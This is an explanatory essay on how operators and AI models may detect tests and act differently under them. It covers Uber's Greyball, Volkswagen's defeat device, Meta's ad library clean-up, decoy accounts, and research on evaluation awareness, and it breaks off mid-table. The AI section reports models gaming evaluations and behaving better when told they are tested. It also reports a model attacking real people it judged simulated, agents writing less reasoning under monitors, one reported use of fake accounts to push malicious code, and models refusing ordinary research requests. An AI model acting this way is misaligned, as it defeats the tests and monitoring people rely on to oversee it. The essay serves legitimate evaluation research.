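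A statistical model could tell the two computers' ads apart with an average score of 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the experiment, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Advertisers were therefore linking the simulated phone and computer, much as they would link a real person's devices.

Solomos and colleagues then compared the trackers and types of ad that their profiles encountered with those in the real users' data. They regard the comparison as strong support for the realism of their design. It is better evidence than a list of interests on a settings page because it covers the trackers and ads actually delivered. But the real users' records came from an earlier study, so the comparison covers only overall patterns and cannot show that a profile received the ads a person with the same history would have seen on the same day. An ad system could show bots a normal mix of ad types and still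 withhold the most valuable ads.

### Crawlers compared with people

Researchers who study online tracking usually collect data with crawlers, programs that visit a long list of websites and record what each page loads. Crawlers don't need invented personalities, but as with synthetic test users, sites may treat them differently from real people.

Zeber, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, compared a crawl with the browsing of about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to take part. The crawler and the users' browsers recorded data with the same software in the summer of 2019. On popular websites, the crawler contacted a median of 11.6 outside domains per visit, while the users' browsers contacted 4.5. For known trackers, the medians were 6.1 and 1.9.

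Anti-bot measures would normally reduce tracking of a crawler, not increase it, since a tracker gains little from following a bot. Zeber and colleagues note that the crawler started each visit with a fresh browser, whereas people's browsers keep cookies and other stored data. People also visit different pages within a site, and some of their browsers may have blocked trackers. These differences make the crawl less representative of human browsing, but they are not cases of sites treating bots differently from people.

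Zeber and colleagues also directly tested the effect of a data-centre address, a common sign of a bot. They ran the same crawler at the same time from a Google data centre and from a home connection in Texas. The address alone did not greatly change the amount of tracking, and the median number of tracking domains was eight in both places. The particular scripts and domains differed somewhat more than they did between identical crawls, but generally less than when the operating system was changed. However, both visitors were bots, as in the YouTube experiment on clicking, so the test did not compare a bot with a real user.

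Similar totals can hide differences in content. Zeber and colleagues looked for browser fingerprinting, in which a script identifies a device by its combination of features, such as its graphics hardware and installed fonts. For each type of fingerprinting, the share of websites using it differed by at most one percentage point between the crawler and the users. But for most types, the domains that supplied the scripts overlapped by only 30% to 40%.

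In *Beyond the Crawl*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025) compared people and a crawler site by site. They paid 30 people to visit 100 assigned websites each, with instructions to open at least ten pages per site, accept cookie banners and solve any puzzles meant to stop bots. A crawler then visited the same 14,895 pages. It scrolled and used a plugin designed to hide signs of automation, but did not log in or accept cookie banners.

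The participants met fingerprinting on 471 websites. The crawler missed it on 211 of them, or 45%. Annamalai and colleagues grouped the missed sites by the page on which the fingerprinting took place:

| Where the crawler missed fingerprinting | Websites | Explanation | Differential treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites it could not open | 15 | Most returned errors associated with bot detection | Probably, in most cases |
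| Login, account and sign-up pages | 15 | Scripts may wait for someone to log in | Probably not |
| Other inner pages | 46 | Scripts may wait for an action, such as clicking on a post | Probably not |
| Home pages | 135 | Mixed, according to a check of 11 sites | In some cases |

A script that runs only after a login or consent works the same way for people and bots, because a person who didn't take that step wouldn't trigger it either. The crawler missed these scripts because it didn't log in or give consent, and its designers had left out the consent step to see what difference it made.

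The home pages are harder to interpret. Annamalai and colleagues visited 11 of them by hand. Five used bot detection that ran after the page had loaded, and the researchers conclude that these sites detected the crawler and so didn't start fingerprinting. Four waited for cookie consent. The researchers could not identify what triggered fingerprinting on the other two.

If those 11 sites were typical, bot detection would account for about 61 of the 135 home pages. Adding the 13 sites that returned suspicious errors gives 74, roughly a third of everything the crawler missed. But with a sample of only 11, the estimate of 61 could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 103. Some of the detection scripts may also have been waiting for signs of human activity, such as mouse movements, and would have treated an idle person the same way.

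The 45% figure therefore combines the effects of websites recognising bots, ordinary differences in behaviour and probably chance, so it doesn't estimate how often websites discriminate against bots. Zeber and colleagues found that crawls made one to seven days apart typically shared less than half of their fingerprinting script addresses, so even a second group of people might not have encountered exactly the same scripts. A fault in the participants' browser extension had the opposite effect, because it hid some of the fingerprinting they encountered.

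More active crawlers encounter more of the tracking that people do. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) found that crawlers run by AI models encountered 82–87% of the tracking organisations that people encountered on the same pages, compared with 58–68% for conventional crawlers.

These comparisons concern tracking scripts, not the ads people saw. A site that withholds a fingerprinting script from a suspected bot may still show it the usual ads. Without the script, advertisers may also lack information they would have used to choose those ads, but neither Zeber and colleagues nor Annamalai and colleagues measured that effect.

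### Ads served to declared bots

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025), a report by Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising data, shows that advertising systems serve ads even to easily recognised bots, so they do not routinely detect bots and refuse to serve them. Adalytics examined records from three sets of bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes. One set belongs to HTTP Archive, a project that studies how web pages are built. Its bots run in data centres and identify themselves as bots, and their name has been on the advertising industry's list of known bots since 2013.

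Over at least five years, the bots in the three sets received ads from thousands of organisations, including Procter & Gamble, Pfizer and the US Navy. Some of these advertisers were apparently paying for filters to keep their ads from being shown to bots. The code of the US Navy's ads, for example, contained a reference to a bot-avoidance product from DoubleVerify, one of the main verification companies.

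The trade site PPC Land quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings. She compared the task to distinguishing a person from "a person-shaped sock puppet that is holding up a sign" that says what it is.

Adalytics also obtained some classifications made by another verification company, Integral Ad Science. Integral's software labelled bots as human 17% of the time when they declared themselves and 77% of the time when they did not. An auditor's sock puppet is closer to the second group, since it tries to pass for a person, and judging by these figures it would have a good chance of going unrecognised.

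In some cases the software correctly labelled a visitor as a bot and an ad still appeared. The visitor was recognised but not treated differently, at least in whether it was shown an ad. The company that classifies the visitor is separate from the site that sells the ad space and the advertiser that buys it, so its label does not necessarily change what they do.

One possible reason for the failures, according to the trade publication AdExchanger, is that the filter may not receive the browser's name, or "user agent", which is where HTTP Archive's bots identify themselves. An advertising buyer told AdExchanger that DoubleVerify's defence assumes that clients pay for checks both before the bid and after the ad appears, and that the later check does receive the name. If so, an advertiser may discover a bot too late to withhold the ad, but could still ask for a refund.

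The records don't show how often filters succeed, because a blocked ad leaves no trace of the advertiser. Some filtering clearly happens, since Adalytics also lists publishers that consistently served no ads to HTTP Archive's bot. An auditor who used that bot to study those sites would have seen no ads because the sites treated it differently from human visitors.

The records also don't show whether the bots received the same ads as people. Adalytics found that some ads appeared personalised, even though the bots had no cookies or browsing history to base them on. A single "targeted" ad therefore doesn't prove that an auditor's invented profile has worked. Comparing randomly assigned groups, as in AdFisher, is more reliable because it tests whether changing the profile changes the ads.

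### Buying ads instead of inventing users

An auditor can avoid the question of whether a profile looks real by buying ads and measuring who receives them. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They placed pairs of ads with the same budget, timing and target audience, and changed only the content, such as the job on offer. If Facebook showed one ad mostly to men and the other mostly to women, the researchers' targeting could not be the reason.

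Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the age, gender and region of the people who had seen each ad, but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their likely race. They repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case the regions themselves made a difference. Ads for different jobs reached noticeably different mixes of men and women, and of Black and white users, although the researchers had asked for the same audience each time.

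The people in this experiment were real Facebook users with their own histories, so the results could not have come from Facebook recognising fake users or from fake users behaving unrealistically. The method still depends on Facebook, which supplies the figures and could in principle recognise the advertiser as a research group and deliver its ads differently.

The method also has a narrower use than a sock puppet. It shows how a platform distributes the ads an auditor bought, but not which ads a particular kind of person sees in a day. To learn that, an auditor still needs a synthetic user or a real one willing to share what appeared on their screen.

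## Have operators deliberately shown testers something different?

Uber gave suspected officials a false version of its app, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. Meta's case is harder to classify. Its staff worked out what regulators were searching for in its public ad database and deleted suspect ads that those searches found. None of these testers was a sock puppet, but people at each company knew of the test and decided how to respond, whereas the bans that ended some TikTok audits were automatic.

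### Uber's Greyball

In late 2014, Uber launched its ride-hailing service in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. City officers posed as customers to build a case against the company. One of them, Erich England, opened the app and tried to hail one of the cars shown on the map. Some of those cars did not exist, and the real drivers he reached soon cancelled, so he did not get an Uber ride that day.

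The New York Times published the explanation more than two years later, in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017). Four current and former Uber employees described a tool called Greyball and supplied documents about it. Uber had used it since as early as 2014, in cities such as Boston, Paris and Las Vegas and in countries including Australia, China and South Korea.

When Uber entered a new city, its local manager tried to identify enforcement officers. Employees drew a digital boundary around government offices and noted who kept opening and closing the app nearby. They checked whether a user's payment card came from an institution such as a police credit union. Officers planning large stings sometimes bought dozens of phones to open new accounts, so employees went to local electronics shops and looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models. Uber had at least a dozen such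 indicators. If these left any doubt about a user, employees searched for that person on social media.

Uber then tagged the account with the word "Greyball" and a string of numbers. The app could show a tagged user a map of "ghost cars" or no available cars. If a driver picked up an officer by mistake, Uber sometimes phoned the driver to tell them to end the ride.

The officers were real people using phones by hand, so software that looks for bots would not be expected to flag them. Their location, payment cards and phones identified them. The false app was hard to notice because customers are used to cars that never arrive and drivers who cancel, and an officer could easily have blamed the failure on bad luck.

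In a statement quoted in *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program* (Vanian, 2017), Uber defended tagging people by saying it denied rides to "fraudulent users". Among these it listed people who wanted to harm drivers, competitors trying to disrupt the service, and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings' meant to entrap drivers".

This was partly true. The New York Times reported that the tool had begun partly as a safety measure, because taxi companies and their workers were attacking Uber drivers in countries such as France, India and Kenya. Uber said hiding its cars from competitors was still the main use. But its engineers saw that the same methods worked on officials, and the company sent a playbook of tactics to managers in more than a dozen countries. A platform could repurpose its software for detecting spam and fake accounts in the same way, since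 that software already sorts users into those the company trusts and those it doesn't.

Five days after the story appeared, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, said that the company would stop using Greyball against law enforcement and other officials, according to Fortune (2017). The promise did not cover the tool's other uses.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's "defeat device" is the clearest proven case of a product that detected its own test. In an official emissions test, a car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers, and nobody turns the steering wheel. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this procedure from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road,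 where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable emissions equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met emissions limits in a laboratory far exceeded them on the road. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. In 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, it admitted that its software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

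The researchers could measure the same car inside and outside the test. Nobody has yet made the equivalent comparison for a recommender system.

### Meta's ad library

Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search for ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to check how well Meta was dealing with scams, such as investment frauds with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

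*Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (Reuters, 31 December 2025) describes what happened next, based on internal documents. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

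According to one memo, the searches found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared, though it is unclear from the documents whether the cleaner search results were the reason.

Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built a list of keywords for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid the fraudulent ads Meta had already taken down. Whenever a new search brought up an ad, Meta's systems checked it again for violations, so the search could lead to the ad's removal.

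Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that none of this was misleading. He said staff had removed the ads from the platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms.

The first part of this reply is fair. Uber's ghost cars helped only Uber, whereas deleting a scam ad protects the people who would have seen it. The second part doesn't follow, because Meta chose which ads to delete by looking where regulators looked. Suppose that 1,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' keywords find 100 of them. Deleting those 100 removes 10% of the scam ads but all of the ones regulators can see. The search results had been a rough sample of the problem, but after the clean-up they mostly measured how thoroughly Meta had copied the regulators' searches.

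Stone also said users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. That is better evidence of real improvement, since ordinary users don't find scams by working through a regulator's list of keywords. But the problem remained large worldwide. An earlier Reuters article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reported that Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that its platforms were showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Stone said the documents behind that article gave a selective view.

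In this case Meta recognised the test queries and didn't need to know who was searching, because everyone saw the same cleaned results. The audit would still mislead even if *r*, as defined earlier, were 0 for everyone who used the library. Searching under a false name from a private phone would not have helped a regulator, but trying an unusual keyword might have turned up plenty of scams.

This only partly fits the definition of audit manipulation, because Meta changed its answers by deleting ads, which also slightly changed the product for the public.

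### How common is this?

Three known cases in more than a decade are little evidence of how often companies do this, because a company that kept the secret, and whose product outsiders couldn't easily measure, would not be among them. Employees exposed Greyball after it had been running for up to three years, and by then at least 50 people at Uber knew about it. Reuters learned about the ad library from internal documents. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for nearly five years before outsiders measured their emissions on the road.

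Some kinds of differential treatment would also be easier to hide than these. Greyball required managers in each city, visits to electronics shops and phone calls to drivers, and anyone involved could have talked. A platform would need only a few engineers to show fewer violent videos to accounts on university networks, and those accounts would still receive a plausible feed.

However, all three companies had an unusually strong motive, because they faced authorities that could ban a product or impose expensive rules. Deception was also unusually easy, because they knew in advance what the test would look like. An academic with twenty sock puppets can't punish an operator, so the operator has less reason to risk deceiving them. It still has some reason, because a damaging study can lead to an investigation, and Meta's staff had journalists in mind as well as regulators.

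### When the operator says the test was fake

Operators can also dismiss what invented users found by arguing that no real person experienced it.

In September 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with academic researchers and campaign groups. They had used test accounts to try 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, and that only eight worked as they should. Meta replied that the report misrepresented how the tools worked, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact.

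The second part of that reply rightly compares the test accounts with real users. But only Meta has the records of what real teenagers see, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show whether the tools work, which is what the researchers asked, because average exposure can fall even if many of them don't. And if a platform promises that adult strangers cannot message teenagers, one such message to a fictitious teenager's account disproves the promise, however unusual the account.

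The same kind of dispute reached a jury in New Mexico, where Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children. His team had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*, the accounts received explicit images even when they had shown no interest in them. Meta also failed to disable the account of a fictional mother who was offering her 13-year-old daughter to traffickers.

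When the trial opened in February 2026, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that "the state rigged this investigation to get a fake result". The Associated Press reported in *New Mexico Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Failing To Protect Children* that Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised". Meta objected that investigators had put photographs of children on the accounts, been slow to report abuse material, and disposed of data from the devices they used.

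The objection about lost data is serious, because without a full record nobody can check what the investigators did to attract the messages. The objection that the accounts were fake weakens some conclusions more than others. The adults who wrote to the decoys were real, and *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators* reports that the state said in its opening statement that the operation had led to three arrests. The decoys could therefore show that predators use the platforms to approach accounts that appear to belong to children, but not how many real children have the same experience, because the investigators decided how each decoy behaved.

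Huff's argument was about what the first section calls a representativeness gap. If Meta's systems had recognized the decoys and shielded them, the state would probably have found less to complain about.

The court accepted only part of the decoy evidence. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to exclude it before the trial, according to *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case*, an article in Daily Citizen, which is run by the advocacy group Focus on the Family. But by mid-March, Meta had gotten most of the information about the state's civil investigation into abuse imagery thrown out, Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation*. Presumably the judge allowed the investigation in principle and then cut much of the detail.

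On 24 March the jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. The judge had told the jurors to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that they settled on 37,500 young users and two violations for each, at $5,000 a violation, and did not explain the figure in court. The penalty therefore depended on an estimate of real users, although the case had started with decoys, and the verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of the decoys. Meta said it would appeal.

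Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. He ruled in August that it had, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. He does not mention the decoy accounts in his reasons, which are set out in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He relied heavily on Meta's own records as evidence of the danger from predators. Staff wrote in a 2019 document that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors to the feature that suggests people a user may know.

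Meta could hardly dismiss those figures as the product of a rigged investigation, and they show how often something happened, which decoys cannot do. But the state could obtain them only by suing. The judge found that the regular reports Meta voluntarily publishes on rule-breaking content did not sufficiently inform the public of the risks to young users. An expert witness had testified that the reports measure how well the company detects problems rather than how common the problems are.

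The state had also asked the court to have its undercover accounts reinstated, according to Fortune (2026), but the judgment contains no such order. An order might have defeated its own purpose, because Meta would have had to know which accounts to leave alone. Krafft and colleagues conceded the same difficulty with authorised research bots.

Biedscheid instead ordered Meta to keep open the Meta Content Library, which gives researchers access to data from its platforms. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who is qualified to use it and which research is worthwhile. That prevents Meta from turning away critics, but it still runs the database and controls what a search returns, as it does with the Ad Library.

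## Can AI models tell a test from real use, and do they act differently?

The strongest AI models can often tell a test from real use. Whether they behave differently depends on the model and the behaviour. One recent model cheated far less when told in its instructions that it was in a benchmark, while its predecessor cheated about as much either way. Another model attacked real people outside its test after reasoning that they were simulated.

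An auditor of a recommender system never sees *r*, the platform's classification of an account as real or fake. With an AI model, any such classification happens inside the model, and testers can get some evidence of it by searching what the model writes, asking it directly, or examining its internal activity. These methods often give different results, so a figure for evaluation awareness depends on the method used.

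### What a model writes as it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers search this text, usually with a second AI model, for remarks that the task looks like a test. Researchers call these remarks "verbalised", or "unprompted" because nobody has asked the model about tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews some early counts of how often models remark that they may be in a test. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, it found such remarks in up to a third of runs. Anthropic, the developer, reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

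The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published more recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier AISI study, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) note that models often mention a possible test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. The 96% figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real use, because a model that raised the question just as often in ordinary conversations would be showing general suspicion, not telling tests from real use.

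Testers usually treat the rate of unprompted mentions as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Sometimes testers also can't see the model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues found no mentions from OpenAI's GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of visible mentions and gives the same caveat. Some developers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, which leave things out. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values slant their answers, reports a rate of detected awareness of 2.6% in summaries and 5.1% in the fuller text.

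The bound may also be getting looser. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December post, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Noticing that a scenario looks staged presumably takes less thought than solving these problems. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

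### Asking a model to sort transcripts

Testers can instead show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. This measures how well the model can recognise a test when asked, even if it would not raise the possibility unprompted.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) built the first dedicated benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They asked nine leading models the same five questions and scored the answers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

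The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. The best result was 0.83, or about five in six pairs ranked correctly. For agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, the best result was 0.95.

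Li and colleagues updated the benchmark in 2026. Their collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and includes tests that developers now use before release. The real-use part includes public chat logs and coding sessions that users chose to publish. Each transcript's score is the share of questions to which the model answers "test".

Li and colleagues also chose questions for each model instead of using one fixed set. From a pool of 20 that included four of Needham and colleagues' five, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five for each model. The fixed set had understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. With the chosen questions, 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family.

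Some of this apparent skill may come from recognising which model wrote the transcript. Collections of real conversations include several AI models, while test transcripts usually come from the model under study. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six, and every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writing model explained 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The difference persisted even when the judge rewrote the last nine messages itself. This complicates deployment simulation, where a new model continues real past conversations.

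In that experiment, the judges also called real-use transcripts tests about half the time. The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. False alarms matter because real conversations vastly outnumber tests. If a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests, and one conversation in a thousand is a test, it will flag about 250 real conversations for every test it catches. A model that behaved well whenever it flagged a conversation as a test would therefore often behave well in real conversations too.

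Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. A finished transcript also gives the model more evidence than it would have mid-conversation. But the bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested, and the questions draw out everything it can recognise.

Whether a model labels a transcript a test can depend heavily on the question it is asked. For two sets of test transcripts based on software and office work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. It seems to have recognised a benchmark made of realistic tasks, and it is hard to say which of the two answers would determine its behaviour.

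### Looking inside the model

A linear probe uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it reads a prompt, rather than anything the model says. The probe is a simple classifier that adds these numbers up with fixed weights to see whether the total differs between test prompts and real ones.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six models whose weights are public. They took 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The two prompts in a pair gave the same task but differed in a few words, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations after the model has read prompt *x*, and *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the real-use and test versions, the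 probe's direction is

*v* = average over the 16 pairs of [*a*(*x*⁺) − *a*(*x*⁻)].

A new prompt's score is how far its activations extend along that direction, *a*(*x*) · *v*/|*v*|. A low score means the activations look more like those of a test.

They then tried the probes on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. For all six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. Probes at other layers did worse, and several in the Olmo models scored below chance.

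The same models rarely mentioned tests. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK prompts from each model, and at least 93.9% of any model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe was also poor at predicting which prompts would draw a mention. The rank correlation between its scores and the mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did better than the probe.

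The models mentioned being tested so rarely that the correlation could not have been high. Even with a perfect probe, it could not have exceeded about 0.4 for the model with the most mentions (6.1% of answers), or about 0.07 for the one with the fewest (0.17%). The low correlation therefore does not by itself show that the models recognise tests without saying so.

It is also uncertain whether such probes detect recognition of a test. The 16 pairs are closely matched in wording, but Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that real user prompts and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that a probe may respond to the typical layout of a benchmark question, though it tested only one small model. Such a probe would score well on benchmarks but miss a test written as a casual chat.

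*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a stricter check, which compares a probe's prediction with a marker that the model was made to produce. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance, and on two of the sets it was not clearly better than chance. Probes built from contrasting prompts, like those of Heidari and colleagues, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

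### Cues in the environment and cues in the task

If models can recognise tests, testers need to know which cues reveal them. Souly and colleagues distinguish the environment (the tools, files and simulated user around the model) from the task the model has to do. An implausibly neat tool result is an environment cue, while a request to weaken another AI model's safety training is a task cue, even if the environment is convincing.

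Souly and colleagues tested whether four models, working as research assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, a program in which another AI model acts as a synthetic test user and invents the output of the tested model's tools. The synthetic user was often unconvincing because it gave the assistant suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results, or didn't write like a real user. They therefore studied the requests made by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and built a simulation with the same tools and patterns.

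To test the environment separately, the researchers summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work, then ran the same tasks in the simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

In that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, but each judge produced the simulated ones itself, so writing style may have made the pairs easier or harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues later described this kind of weakness.

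When the task changed to one with an opportunity for sabotage, all the models that judged the transcripts could tell the simulation from real use. They often explained that the simulated situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions. The environment was nearly the same as before, so they must have recognized the simulation from the task.

A well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from this cue even if the simulation were perfect. Testers want to know what a model would do with an opportunity to cause serious harm, and few people currently give a model such an opportunity in ordinary use. If testers made the task more ordinary, they would no longer be testing the behaviour they were worried about.

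Souly and colleagues point out that this need not make the test misleading. If a real task of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test still shows how it would behave in the real task. The argument is strongest for jobs that companies already give their models and weaker for rare emergencies, since nobody has records of how suspicious models are in real ones.

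The study found no research sabotage by any of the four models. When it could reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17% of cases, compared with 36% for Sonnet 4.5. In most cases, then, the models didn't mention a test, and they didn't sabotage the research in those cases either. That is mildly reassuring, but the models may have recognized some of those tests without saying so.

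These rates also depend on how testers count. Petri's simulated user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, and often does so after the model voices suspicion. A tester who counts only the final version of the conversation will find fewer expressions of suspicion than one who counts every version.

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the study's simulated safety research, for example because they objected to reducing other models' independence. Sonnet 4.5 also refused AISI staff twice in real work. One request was to reformat text describing the study's scenarios, and the model said it did not want to assist with research involving deception. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals were not purely a product of the tests.

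### Why stated suspicion and good behaviour go together

Testers often compare the runs in which a model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models refused harmful requests more often when they mentioned a test. This difference doesn't by itself show that the suspicion caused the refusals, or that the models would have complied in real use.

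But the prompt may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. A crude request for bomb-making instructions looks like a standard test question, and models tend to refuse it because it is plainly harmful. A subtler request is less likely to cause either reaction. Suspicion and refusal would then occur together even if suspicion had no effect. Or the model may already be likely to refuse and mention the test as one more reason.

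Comparisons between models have the same problem, because training can make a newer model both better behaved and more likely to suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests because their training had improved or because they were aware of the tests.

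Feng and colleagues tried to separate the causes by changing a model's internal activity. They recorded individual neurons in QwQ-32B, an open model, as it wrote sentences about being in a test and other sentences in the same answers. They selected the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most and, in new runs, fixed each at its average level for the other sentences. In this model and three versions of another, the share of runs that mentioned tests fell from between 13% and 52%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

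QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change, but Feng and colleagues estimate that the model's written suspicion of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Refusals also fell in runs that contained no mention of a test. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model had been behaving well because it thought it was in a test.

About half the drop in refusals occurred because the original change weakened refusal directly, rather than by suppressing suspicion. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, in proportion to its activity. For many of the selected neurons, part of that pattern pushes the model towards refusal. When the researchers held the neurons fixed but left that part alone, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare.

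Roughly two-fifths of the drop remains, and some of that could come from the model recognizing the test without writing so. But the result suggests that when an experiment adjusts a model's internal activity, a change in the model's behavior may not be an effect of test awareness.

### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can get around the problem of correlation by deliberately changing the model's belief and measuring the effect. The simplest way is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* reran its main experiment with a sentence at the start of each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models mentioned a test more often, and the bias in their answers fell sharply.

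This means the bias in the original study was probably not a product of the test. If the models had already assumed that they were being tested, telling them so should have changed little.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much two versions of a model can differ. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, then added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

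| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
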